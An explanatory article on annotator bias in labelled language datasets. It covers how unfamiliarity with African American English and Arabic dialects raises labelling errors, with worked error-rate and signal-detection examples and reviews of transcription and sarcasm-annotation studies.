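# Annotator bias in labelled language datasets: how unfamiliarity with a dialect produces more labelling errors for its speakers

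## How texts are labelled and what counts as a labelling error

Annotator bias is systematic error in the labels that people, called annotators, attach to the texts of a dataset. Much language technology depends on such labels. A filter for abusive posts on a social network, for instance, typically learns from thousands of posts that annotators have marked as offensive or inoffensive, and its developers then test it on other posts labelled in the same way. Annotators may be crowd workers, employees or experts, and they often have to read texts in a dialect they do not speak. If they misread the dialect, or judge its speakers more harshly than they judge other people, those speakers' texts receive more wrong labels, and a model trained on the labels learns to make the same errors. Researchers have studied the problem most closely for African American English (AAE), a variety that many African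 Americans speak, and for the varieties of Arabic.

### From a text to a label

A dataset's creators start with a sample of texts, say a few thousand tweets. They then choose a set of labels and write guidelines for assigning them. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) distinguishes the set of labels, which determines what distinctions the data can express, from the guidelines, which explain how to label a given text.

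Next, several annotators label each text. Many projects hire them through crowdsourcing platforms. In *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) describe crowdsourcing as cheaper than using trained experts and easier to scale, but crowd workers as harder to train and less representative of the population than one might hope. The dataset's creators then aggregate the labels, combining those for each text into a single label, usually by majority vote. For part of their work on sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) bought three outside labels per tweet and kept the most common one.

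The combined label goes into the dataset, but the individual ones (annotator-level labels, ideally with a record of who gave each) are often left out. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, describes a shortage of datasets that keep them. Finally, developers train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. A recurring labelling error therefore does damage twice, because the model learns the error and the test then counts it as correct.

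### Dialects have rules

A dialect is traditionally defined as a regional or local variety of a language. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) also applies the word to national varieties and to varieties associated with a social group, and this broader sense is the useful one here. Whether a variety is called a dialect or a language matters little. As the Linguistic Society of America pointed out in a 1997 resolution on AAE, people call the varieties of Chinese "dialects" although their speakers cannot understand each other, but call Swedish and Norwegian "languages" although their speakers generally can. The resolution's main point was that AAE is systematic and rule-governed like every other natural variety, and that it is incorrect to describe it as "slang" or "broken English".

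Two verb markers illustrate this. The first is habitual "be". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, though she may well be silent at the moment. A survey chapter on AAE in APiCS, a reference work on contact languages, shows how exact the rule is. Speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" because church after church has its pool there, but they reject the same sentence about a single pool, which stays in one place and so can't be there only from time to time.

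The second marker is stressed "been", which linguists often write as BIN. It places an event, or the start of one, in the distant past: "Sue BIN sung" means that she sang a long time ago. So a child who says "I been did my homework" finished it long ago. The linguist Taylor Jones, in *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* (2018), warns that outsiders tend to hear a faulty version of "I have been doing my homework", which would mean that the child has *not* finished. (In a tweet the stress is usually invisible, so a reader who does not know the construction has even less to go on.)

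In the Arab world, people use Modern Standard Arabic for news, law and schooling, but they talk and post online in regional varieties. Speakers of different varieties may not understand each other, and the same word may mean quite different things from one variety to another.

### Three standards of correctness

A label can only be called wrong by comparison with a reference label, which is the label treated as right. Reference labels can come from at least three sources, which do not always give the same label for the same text.

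One standard for judging a label is **the author's intention**. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had already posted. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without the sarcasm. A trained linguist read the explanations and threw out unclear cases. Of the 1,236 tweets submitted as sarcastic, 777 passed all the checks, which suggests that even authors' labels for their own tweets need checking. An annotator who marks one of the remaining tweets as sincere has made an error, because its author meant it as sarcasm.

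But authors are usually unavailable to ask, because most datasets consist of posts by strangers. The natural substitute is **the understanding of the speech community**, meaning what fluent speakers of the dialect take the text to say and do. Deciding who belongs to that community is difficult. Some studies define an in-group annotator by fluency, others by race or country, and these criteria pick out different people (not all African Americans speak AAE, for example). Members of a community will also disagree about some posts.

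The last standard is **a written rule**. A social media company, for example, wants labels that apply its content policy, whatever the annotators think of it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation and contrasts it with descriptive annotation, in which a dataset's creators want each annotator's own view, as in a survey. The advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can read it and object to it. But it also has gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement, and it may disregard a marginalised group's norms from the outset if its writers consulted nobody from that group.

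Suppose an AAE speaker writes a post affectionately teasing a friend with a word that outsiders regard as a slur, and other AAE speakers would understand it that way. "Offensive" is still the correct label under a policy that forbids the word in every context. Anyone who reports an error rate for such posts has therefore chosen a standard for what counts as correct, whether or not they state it.

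### Where "error" is clear and where it is disputed

For some tasks, such as transcription, the choice hardly matters. The right answer is the words the speaker said, and someone who knows the dialect can check the transcript against the recording, though this may not happen. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues note in *Testifying While Black* (2019) that American court reporters must reach 95% or 98% accuracy for certification, depending on the certifying body, but that the test does not cover nonstandard dialects.

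Intended sarcasm is nearly as clear when the author has said what they meant. When Oprea and Magdy compared outside annotators' labels with the authors' own, the majority label reached an F-score of 0.616. (The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sarcastic tweets that the annotators found with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were right.) The annotators all shared the same gender and country, to limit differences in how they understood sarcasm. Outsiders therefore miss a good deal of what authors intend even without an unfamiliar dialect. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduced a later dataset with labels from both authors and outside readers, which allows the same kind of comparison.

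Labelling errors are harder to define for offensiveness. Röttger and colleagues hold that for hate speech "there is no single objective truth", and they ran a small experiment to show how much labels depend on the instructions. Sixty annotators, in three random groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that each tweet was hateful. The second decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

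The personal-view group agreed on 73.9% of judgements on average, but its Fleiss' kappa was only 0.20. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have given about 67% agreement. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78. The short definition did not help, with a kappa of 0.15.

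Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement in the personal-view group, since annotators given a full rule for much the same task were far more consistent. But agreement doesn't make labels correct, since twenty annotators who all misread "I been did my homework" in the same way would still have a kappa of 1.

Other tasks have the same problem in milder forms. Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example of "social media", which a grammarian can analyse as an adjective plus a noun or as a compound of two nouns. Two competent annotators may disagree about it without either being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that in two datasets where people compare or rate chatbot answers, over 30% of the examples contain disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check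 on whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones. There is no settled theory for distinguishing errors from legitimate variation, as *VariErr NLI* (2024) acknowledges. It tries to separate them by having annotators explain their labels and later validate the explanations.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets with surface markers of African American English (AAE) tended to have higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. This correlation alone does not prove that the ratings are wrong, and one could argue that annotators are entitled to their views.

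Some disagreements between annotators are differences of opinion, as when an annotator understands a post and dislikes it. But an annotator who mistakes a joke for a threat because they do not know the expression has misunderstood the post, and their judgement of its offensiveness rests on that mistake. Under a descriptive scheme, the label still records their honest reaction, but as evidence about the post it is wrong by the standards of both the author and the community.

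### Error rates by group

Once there is a reference label, one can count errors separately for each group of texts. Call a text positive if it has the property in question (here, offensiveness) and negative if it does not. For texts from group *g* there are two rates:

- a_g = P(labelled positive | truly negative, g), the share of inoffensive texts that annotators mark as offensive, or the false positive rate of the labels;
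- b_g = P(labelled negative | truly positive, g), the share of offensive texts that annotators let through.

If either rate differs between groups, the labels have a group-dependent error rate. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) study such labels in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. In one of their examples, every label for group A is correct (a = b = 0), while in group B a truly negative case has a 70% chance of being labelled positive (a = 0.7) and a truly positive case is always labelled correctly (b = 0).

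Much smaller differences are enough to distort a dataset. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 posts, of which 100 are truly offensive. Annotators miss 10% of the offensive posts in both groups, but they wrongly flag 5% of the inoffensive posts in the first group and 20% in the second.

| | First group (a = 5%, b = 10%) | Second group (a = 20%, b = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly offensive posts | 100 | 100 |
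| Offensive posts with the right label | 90 | 90 |
| Inoffensive posts with an "offensive" label | 45 | 180 |
| All posts with an "offensive" label | 135 | 270 |

The second group now looks twice as offensive as the first, although the true rates of offensive text are equal. Two thirds of the second group's "offensive" labels are false, compared with a third of the first group's.

In general, if p_g is the true share of positive texts, the share labelled positive is (1 − b_g)p_g + a_g(1 − p_g). When the property is rare, most of the errors come from the second term, because a_g applies to the 900 inoffensive posts in this example and b_g only to the 100 offensive ones. Raising a_g by 15 percentage points added 135 false positive labels, while raising b_g by the same amount would have removed only 15 true ones.

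Nobody can infer any of this from the totals alone. The second group would also have received 270 labels if annotators had made errors at the same rates as for the first group (a = 5%, b = 10%) and about 259 of its posts had been truly offensive. Telling the two situations apart requires checking the posts against reference labels.

### Label bias, random error and biased sampling

Label bias, then, is error that leans in one direction for a group. Random error falls evenly. A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button does so on everybody's posts, and a and b come out the same for both groups. Equal rates cannot create a gap where there is none: the difference between the groups' labelled shares is the true difference times (1 − a − b), so in the example, with a = 5% and b = 10% for everyone, both groups would show 135. Extra annotators also help against random slips, since their mistakes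 rarely coincide, whereas a majority vote preserves any misreading that most of the annotators share. (An annotator who is strict with all groups alike is a different case again. Their errors lean one way, but not against anyone in particular.)

Biased sampling is a fault in the choice of texts, and it can occur even when every label is right. If a team collected one group's posts by searching for insults and the other's at random, it might well end up with 270 truly offensive posts from the first group and 135 from the second, the same totals that would otherwise point to labelling errors. The team would need a new sample, because relabelling the posts would not correct the imbalance. A perfectly representative sample, however, would not have prevented the labelling errors in the table.

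*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019), an early general account of these distinctions, traces biased predictions to four origins. Two of these are the labels and the sample, and the paper calls bias from the sample "selection bias". Its standard example of selection bias is grammatical analysis software trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. The software works best on the language of the middle-aged white men who wrote most of those articles. Problems with the labels and the sample can also occur together, and then it is hard to say how much each contributes.

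Shah and colleagues define label bias as a divergence between the distribution of labels for a group and the ideal distribution. The second group in the table meets this definition, since 27% of its posts are labelled offensive and only 10% are. But a group's labels can match the ideal distribution and still contain many errors, which a pair of error rates would reveal. If annotators missed 90% of a group's 100 offensive posts and flagged 10% of its 900 inoffensive ones, they would label 100 posts as offensive, matching the ideal distribution even though 90 of those 100 labels would be false.

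Hovy and Prabhumoye define label bias even more broadly. They include errors by inattentive annotators and disagreements between careful annotators when more than one label is valid, as when "social" in "social media" is tagged as an adjective or a noun. In the narrower sense, neither is label bias unless it affects one group more than another. Their third source of label bias is a mismatch between the linguistic and social norms of writers and annotators. For example, annotators may mistake harmless banter for hate speech because they do not know how its speakers talk to each other.

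## Misunderstanding a text in an unfamiliar dialect

Some annotators mistake harmless banter for hate speech because they cannot follow the dialect, even if they have no prejudice against its speakers. The same misunderstanding can affect any label that depends on meaning, including labels that involve no moral judgement, such as sarcasm or sentiment.

### Unknown grammar and false friends

Some misunderstandings come from grammar. Readers who misinterpret stressed "been" or habitual "be" can reverse or narrow a speaker's meaning. *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021), an article on court transcripts, gives the example "she been married", which many outsiders would take to mean that she is no longer married, although she still is. Another of Alger's examples is "the coffee be cold". A reader who takes "be" for a careless "is" would mistake a standing complaint about a café for a remark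 about one cup.

Other constructions can mislead readers about who did what. *Black English for Lawyers* opens with a quiz that includes the sentence "Mary come talkin' bout I stole the TV". Here "talkin' bout" introduces a quotation, so "I" refers to Mary, and the sentence reports her saying that she stole the TV. A reader who doesn't know the dialect may well conclude that the speaker stole it.

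People also misread AAE in writing, where accent cannot be the cause. The same guide describes a 2021 case in which a defendant had answered "Yea" when asked in a Facebook message whether he was "tryna get ah glick", meaning a gun. A federal appeals court concluded that he had attempted to trade for it. "Tryna" looks like "trying to", but in AAE it often expresses only a wish or an intention, so the exchange did not necessarily describe an attempt. Much like annotators, the judges were reading a stranger's message and putting it in a category.

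"Tryna" is almost a false friend, a word or phrase that exists in two varieties with different meanings. Readers usually notice when they don't know a word, but they may not realize they have misunderstood a false friend, because they already have a meaning for it. "A minute" is an AAE example. In a report on a workshop for judges, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quoted a speaker who explained that in the Black community "a minute" could be an hour or even six hours.

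Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, estimate that Moroccans and Egyptians understand each other's varieties of Arabic about as well as Spanish and Romanian speakers understand each other's languages. The same word or phrase often has different meanings in different varieties. They give three examples, spelled here in their letter-by-letter transliteration. *Zahry* means "my luck" in Tunisian Arabic and "pink" in Levantine Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine. The phrase *yETyk AlEfyap* wishes a Levantine listener good health, but to a Moroccan it means "go to hell". *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco, while in Yemen it is a type of singing that has become popular during the war.

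A Moroccan annotator who labels Yemeni posts about this music will probably flag inoffensive ones, which raises the false positive rate for Yemenis. A Yemeni annotator who labels Moroccan posts may instead miss real insults. Unfamiliarity can therefore make a group's texts look more or less offensive than they are, depending partly on which outsiders read them.

Annotators can't always tell how well they know a dialect. Many Arabic speakers have a passive knowledge of Egyptian Arabic because it dominates Arabic-language media, and Bergman and Diab warn that such people may consider themselves fluent and still miss local expressions and cultural references.

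### Guessing from familiar words

If a task doesn't let annotators skip a text, an annotator who understands only part of it has to guess the label from that part. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) reproduces a YouTube comment in strongly dialectal Arabic that contains the Modern Standard Arabic insult "you insect". The dataset's three annotators, an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan, all labelled it as hate speech. They may have understood every word, but they could have guessed the label from the insult alone.

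An annotator who understands only the word "insect" in a text may guess that the text is offensive. The guess will often be right, since people who call someone an insect usually mean to insult them. It will be wrong when the writer is teasing a friend or quoting somebody else's abuse, but the annotator cannot distinguish these cases from real insults by that word alone. Groups whose ordinary joking includes words that sound harsh elsewhere would therefore have more of their texts wrongly labelled "offensive".

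Familiar words in a text can also suggest conflicting labels. The writer of another example tweet says, in rough translation, that they used to like the singer Ricky Martin but found him disgusting after something he said. Two annotators labelled it negative and one labelled it positive. Nobody recorded why, but someone who understood only the part about liking him could easily have chosen "positive".

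### Why transcription is a clean test

Transcription distinguishes comprehension from opinion better than a label such as "hate speech" does, because the correct transcript doesn't depend on what the transcriber thinks of the words.

To test Philadelphia court reporters, Jones and colleagues recorded nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City. Each speaker read 83 sentences, taken from real speech, that covered 13 features of the dialect, such as habitual "be" and stressed "been". The listeners were 27 working reporters, a third of the city's official pool. They heard each sentence twice, at high volume, and then had ten seconds to transcribe it and paraphrase it in "classroom English". They said that the audio was better than what they were used to in court and that they had more than enough time.

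On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right. The best reporter got 91.2% of the words right and the worst 58.4%, according to Accurso's *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony*, a news article that quotes the published study. So none reached the 95% that their certification requires. In 701 of the 2,241 transcriptions (31%), the errors changed who did what, when or where, or altered the force of the sentence.

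Two of the mistranscriptions show how different these errors can be:

| The speaker said | Meaning | The reporter wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "he don't be in that neighborhood" | He isn't usually in that neighbourhood | "We going to be in this neighborhood" |
| "Mark sister friend been got married" | A friend of Mark's sister got married long ago | "Wallets is the friend big" |

The first transcript is more dangerous because it is a plausible sentence, yet it turns a man's habitual absence into a group's plan to be there. Anyone who reads the second will notice the error. In another case, a reporter mistook the "been" in "been got home" for a man named Ben.

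The errors also seem to have clustered in certain sentences. The sentences that Jones quotes average about six words. If the reporters had missed 17% of words at random, they would have got only about a third of six-word sentences entirely right (0.829 to the sixth power is 0.32), but they got nearly 60% right. One would expect this if a reporter who meets an unknown construction or pronunciation can no longer follow the whole sentence.

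The paraphrases were much worse. In Jones's own summary, the reporters paraphrased 33% of the sentences correctly on average but failed 77% of the time. These figures cannot both be right. Accurso also gives 33%, so the 77% should probably be 67%.

The paraphrasing result is arguably more relevant to text labelling, because annotators who read a text don't have to decipher an accent but still have to work out the meaning. Some court reporters transcribed every word of a sentence correctly and then paraphrased it wrongly. Paraphrasing is a less reliable measure than transcription, though, because someone has to judge whether a paraphrase is close enough, and court reporters don't paraphrase as part of their job.

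Black reporters did not transcribe the dialect significantly more accurately than white reporters, and they often told the researchers that they "don't speak like that". But in the passage that Accurso quotes, the study found that nonblack reporters were significantly worse at conveying the meaning, although neither group seemed to understand most of what it heard.

Jones's summary includes no comparison with standard English, so the reporters' accuracy can be compared only with the certification level. The 17% of words they missed must include some that they would have missed in any dialect. Some changes may also have been deliberate because, as Alger explains, the readers of transcripts expect reporters to "clean up" speech that they consider ungrammatical. This might explain an occasional missing "been", but it can't explain errors like "Wallets is the friend big".

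A newer experiment, reported in Walker's *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (2026), tested private transcription services on both Black English and Standard American English. Human transcribers and AI both made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that would matter in a legal case. This makes it much harder to attribute the Philadelphia result to the general difficulty of transcribing speech. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that automatic speech recognition also often makes more errors on stigmatised varieties such as AAE, and attributes this partly to training recordings that favour prestigious varieties.

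### Sarcasm in other people's Arabic

Transcription experiments test listening, but most annotators read. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) tested reading in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*. They used 1,400 Arabic sentences, 200 of them sarcastic. According to the paper, each sentence's writer had already labelled it for sarcasm and dialect. They then recruited 22 native Arabic speakers through a crowdsourcing platform and collected five new pairs of labels for each sentence. Eleven of the annotators had grown up speaking Egyptian Arabic, six Levantine, four Maghrebi (the Arabic of western North Africa) and one Gulf Arabic.

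Levantine speakers were the best at detecting sarcasm, with an F-score of 0.58. The Gulf speaker scored 0.53, the Egyptians 0.50 and the Maghrebi speakers 0.48. Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect and on dialects they know, and they recommend hiring native speakers of each dialect. The scores for each combination of annotator and text give this only limited support:

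| Sarcasm F-score of annotators who speak | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts | Modern Standard Arabic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11 people) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The recommendation looks reasonable along the rows. Egyptians and Maghrebi speakers, for example, did best on their own dialect. But the scores in a row come from different texts, and sarcasm is far more common in some dialects' texts than in others, which strongly affects the F-score. Maghrebi writers meant 39% of their sentences sarcastically, while Gulf writers meant 6% of theirs that way. An annotator who labelled every sentence sarcastic without reading it would score 0.56 on the Maghrebi texts and 0.11 on the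 Gulf texts.

The fairer comparison is within columns, because everyone in a column labelled texts from the same pool. Native speakers did not clearly beat every group of outsiders in any column. Levantine speakers did slightly better than Egyptians on Egyptian texts, Egyptians did slightly better than Levantine speakers on Levantine texts, and Levantine speakers equalled Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi texts. But native speakers sometimes did much better than a particular group of outsiders, as Maghrebi speakers did compared with Egyptians on Maghrebi texts.

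The native speakers' score on Gulf texts comes from one person, who labelled 62 of the 176 sentences. Only ten of the 176 are sarcastic, so this annotator probably saw three or four of those, and a different answer on one would have changed the score considerably. The other groups have only four or six people each, so one careful or careless annotator can account for much of the difference.

Self-reported familiarity with a dialect did not help much either. Annotators had listed the dialects they knew, and in seven cases speakers of one dialect who claimed to know another can be compared with those who did not. The ones who claimed to know it did better in two cases, worse in four and equally well in one. For instance, Maghrebi speakers who said they knew Levantine scored 0.29 on Levantine texts, while those who said they didn't scored 0.41. Abu Farha and Magdy suggest that some annotators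 were guessing or had underestimated their familiarity. Both are possible, but if either is true, these results can't count as evidence that familiarity improves labels.

### Recognising a dialect and understanding it

The annotators' attempts to name each sentence's dialect are revealing in a different way. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the dataset's own:

| Annotators who speak | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts | Modern Standard Arabic texts |
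|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 88% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 37% |
| Levantine | 53% | 29% | 61% | 42% | 73% |
| Gulf | 50% | 20% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Maghrebi | 43% | 11% | 47% | 42% | 77% |

The Egyptians' 88% on their own dialect overstates how well they recognised it, because they also gave the label "Egyptian" to more than half of the texts in every other variety, including 58% of the Levantine ones and 54% of those in Modern Standard Arabic. Someone who labelled every text Egyptian would have scored 100% on the Egyptian ones. The Gulf speaker similarly labelled 58% of the Levantine texts as Gulf. Abu Farha and Magdy note the resemblance to Zaidan and Callison-Burch's earlier finding, in *Arabic Dialect Identification* (2014), that annotators tend to over-identify their own dialect.

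This habit could be a problem for dataset creators who ask annotators which texts are in their dialect and then trust them to label those texts. Half of the annotators in this study were Egyptian. If a dataset's creators had sorted the sentences by these annotators' answers, they would have classed many Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi sentences as Egyptian, and the labels would have come from readers who didn't realise they were reading another dialect.

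Levantine speakers, by contrast, recognised only 29% of the texts in their own dialect and took 40% of them for Gulf Arabic. Yet they detected sarcasm better than any other group, so failing to identify a dialect doesn't necessarily mean failing to understand it. One reason for the confusion may be that southern Levantine dialects are close to Gulf Arabic. A short sentence may also be natural in several dialects, which makes a single "correct" label partly arbitrary.

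Even so, annotators do seem to understand a text better when they recognise its dialect. Abu Farha and Magdy compared the sarcasm scores for sentences whose dialect the annotators had identified correctly with the scores for the rest. The scores were higher for the correctly identified sentences in 15 of the 20 combinations of annotator group and text dialect, and lower in four. Egyptians scored 0.63 on the Egyptian texts they recognised as Egyptian and 0.33 on those they did not.

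This is probably the study's best evidence that comprehension matters, though other causes could explain some of the pattern. Sentences with an obvious dialect may also have more obvious sarcasm, and attentive annotators would do better at both tasks whatever dialect they spoke.

The reference labels may also be unreliable. Keleg and colleagues describe the 1,200 non-sarcastic sentences as tweets from an earlier dataset, and only the 200 sarcastic ones as contributed by the people who wrote them. If so, only one seventh of the labels can be relied on to reflect what the writer intended.

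Abu Farha and Magdy's 22 annotators are too few, and too unevenly spread across dialects, to establish that native speakers in general label sarcasm more accurately. The recommendation to hire native speakers may still be right. In a much larger comparison, Bergman and Diab found that annotators living in Morocco matched the labels of local experts best on Moroccan posts, although those labels concerned hate speech and so reflect how strictly annotators judge it as well as how well they understand the posts.

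### Disagreement grows with dialectness

Keleg and colleagues looked for the effects of misunderstanding across many datasets. They did not know which dialects most of the annotators spoke, so they used a measure of how dialectal each text was. This measure, the Arabic Level of Dialectness (ALDi), is a score that a trained model estimates, from 0 for a sentence in Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for a strongly dialectal one. Nearly all educated Arabic speakers can read the standard language, so if dataset creators assign texts to annotators at random, a higher score means a greater chance that the annotator will struggle to understand the text.

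The researchers found 15 suitable datasets, counting a collection of texts once for each task it was labelled for. They sorted each dataset's texts into ten bins by ALDi score and calculated the percentage of texts in each bin on which all the annotators agreed. Twelve of the datasets had labels for something other than dialect, such as sarcasm, sentiment, offensiveness or stance. In eight of these, this percentage fell clearly as the score rose, and a second statistical method identified the same eight.

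The eight datasets are not fully independent. They come from five collections of text, and three of them apply different labels to largely the same tweets about vaccines, digital technology and women's empowerment. In a dataset where annotators labelled each tweet's speech act, such as assertion or question, agreement was higher for more dialectal tweets.

In the three datasets where annotators had to name the dialect, agreement also rose for sentences scored as more dialectal, probably because these contain more clues to where the writer comes from. For the same reason, Keleg and colleagues propose sending high-scoring texts to native speakers first.

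Misunderstanding is a natural explanation for the eight declines, but the content of dialectal texts could also explain them. People use the standard language mostly for formal purposes, so dialectal texts may contain more irony and private feeling, and even readers who understand them perfectly might disagree about them. A direct test would compare annotators who speak a text's dialect with annotators who don't. If agreement stayed high among the native speakers and fell among the others, comprehension would be the likely cause. Keleg and colleagues lacked the information about annotators needed for this comparison and left a controlled experiment to future work.

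Their breakdown by label does fit the idea of guessing. They divided the texts by majority label and found the most consistent decline for the labels that record an absence: "not sarcastic", "neutral" and "non-offensive". To label a text as offensive, an annotator may need to understand only one word of it. To label it as inoffensive, they have to be confident that there is no insult anywhere, including in the parts that they find hard to follow. A reader who understands half of a harmless post can't rule out an insult in the other half, and different readers will resolve that doubt differently. (Keleg and colleagues also suggest that annotators may expect dialectal texts to be more personal, and they consider both explanations unproven.)

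If annotators are least consistent about inoffensive posts when the dialect is strong, many of the resulting errors could be false positives.

For the same reason, agreement between annotators is a poor substitute for accuracy. If three annotators recognise only "you insect" in a strongly dialectal text, they will probably all choose the same label, even if the writer was joking. An agreement check would miss this error, though it would flag a harmless post that left the annotators unsure.

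## Judging other groups' texts by a stricter standard

An annotator may understand a post and still mislabel it, because they need less evidence to condemn an outsider than to condemn someone from their own group. Suppose a Moroccan annotator understands two rude but harmless jokes, one by a Moroccan and one by an Iraqi. If the annotator accepts the first as banter but marks the second as hateful, the Iraqi's post is mislabelled, and knowing the Iraqi dialect better would not have prevented the error.

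In the finished dataset, an error caused by too strict a standard looks the same as one caused by misunderstanding, but the remedy may be different. An annotator who can't follow a dialect needs to learn it or leave its texts to others, whereas one who is too strict may only need better instructions or an incentive. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook checked its systems and human labellers for fairness. It cites psychological research in which people changed how much evidence they required when they had an incentive to do so.

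### Measuring ability and strictness separately

Signal detection theory is a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Psychologists adopted it to study perception and memory. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) applies it to judgements of whether sentences sound acceptable.

In the model, each post gives the annotator an impression of how offensive it is. Offensive posts give stronger impressions on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap because a joke can look nasty and a veiled insult can look mild. The annotator labels a post offensive if the impression exceeds their threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from offensive and harmless posts follow two normal curves of equal width.

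Two rates are enough to locate the curves and the threshold. The hit rate H is the share of truly offensive posts that the annotator labels offensive (1 − b_g in the earlier notation), and F is the false positive rate (a_g). The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.85) = 1.04 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures **ability**, the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who can't tell offensive posts from harmless ones.
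- c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 measures **strictness**, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is 0 when the annotator misses the same share of offensive posts as they wrongly flag of harmless ones. A lower c means that the annotator condemns more readily.

Suppose an annotator has H = 0.85 and F = 0.10 on their own group's posts. On another group's posts, F rises to 0.30 while H stays the same. It is tempting to conclude that the annotator has simply become stricter, but a merely stricter annotator would also have caught more of the offensive posts. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if only one of the two quantities had changed:

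| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's posts | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Other group's posts | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Only strictness changes | 0.92 | 0.18 | 2.32 | −0.26 |
| Only ability changes | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.56 | 0.12 |

Greater strictness or lower ability alone would have raised the false positive rate to 18%, so telling them apart requires the hit rate. Greater strictness raises the hit rate and lower ability reduces it, but in this example the two effects cancel out.

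A combined score, such as the F-scores Abu Farha and Magdy reported for sarcasm, also hides the difference. A low F-score could mean that an annotator couldn't recognise sarcasm in a dialect, or that they could but were too hesitant or too quick to label it.

### A lower threshold or a harsher impression

A low c shows that an annotator readily labels posts offensive, but not why. An unfamiliar dialect might sound aggressive to outsiders, so that every post in it seems somewhat more offensive to them than to a native speaker. More posts would then exceed an annotator's threshold even if the threshold did not change, and H and F would be the same as if it had fallen. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, a study of how people detect gender discrimination, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) note that the theory counts such a uniform shift as "response bias", the usual name for what c measures.

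Outsiders may also misread only the harmless posts, for instance because they don't recognise the jokes. If the other group's harmless posts seemed about three quarters of a standard deviation more offensive and nothing else changed, F would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and H would stay at 0.85, as in the example. The annotator's c would fall from 0.12 to −0.26 even though they applied the same standard to everyone.

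A low d′ is also ambiguous. Bakalar and colleagues point out that it may mean the posts are hard to judge, or that annotators don't care much about mistakes on a certain group's posts and rush through them. Annotators can therefore score low on ability because of prejudice, or high on strictness because they innocently misunderstood the posts.

### Moroccan annotators and posts from ten countries

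The study by Bergman and Diab is the main evidence that annotators are stricter with other varieties of Arabic. They took Facebook content from a dataset meant for testing hate speech classifiers, which annotators living in Morocco had already labelled. They sampled about 3,000 items each from Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. For each country, experts with native fluency and local knowledge identified each item's variety and origin. The researchers then removed content from elsewhere, and the experts labelled the rest "delete" or "ignore" according to written guidelines. Bergman and Diab treated the experts' labels as correct.

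The Morocco-based annotators were most accurate on Moroccan content, where 87% of their labels matched the experts'. They were also more lenient with it than with content from other countries, and the difference was statistically significant for every country except Saudi Arabia.

The Saudi exception may not mean much. The experts judged 74% of the Arabic items in the Saudi sample not to be Saudi, perhaps because many immigrants live in Saudi Arabia. That left about 350 items, based on the size of the subset Bergman and Diab used to check agreement, and a real difference is harder to detect in a small sample. The Saudi set also had an unusually high share of Modern Standard Arabic (31%), which educated Moroccans can read. But the Algerian set had nearly as much (27%), and the annotators were still stricter with it than with Moroccan content.

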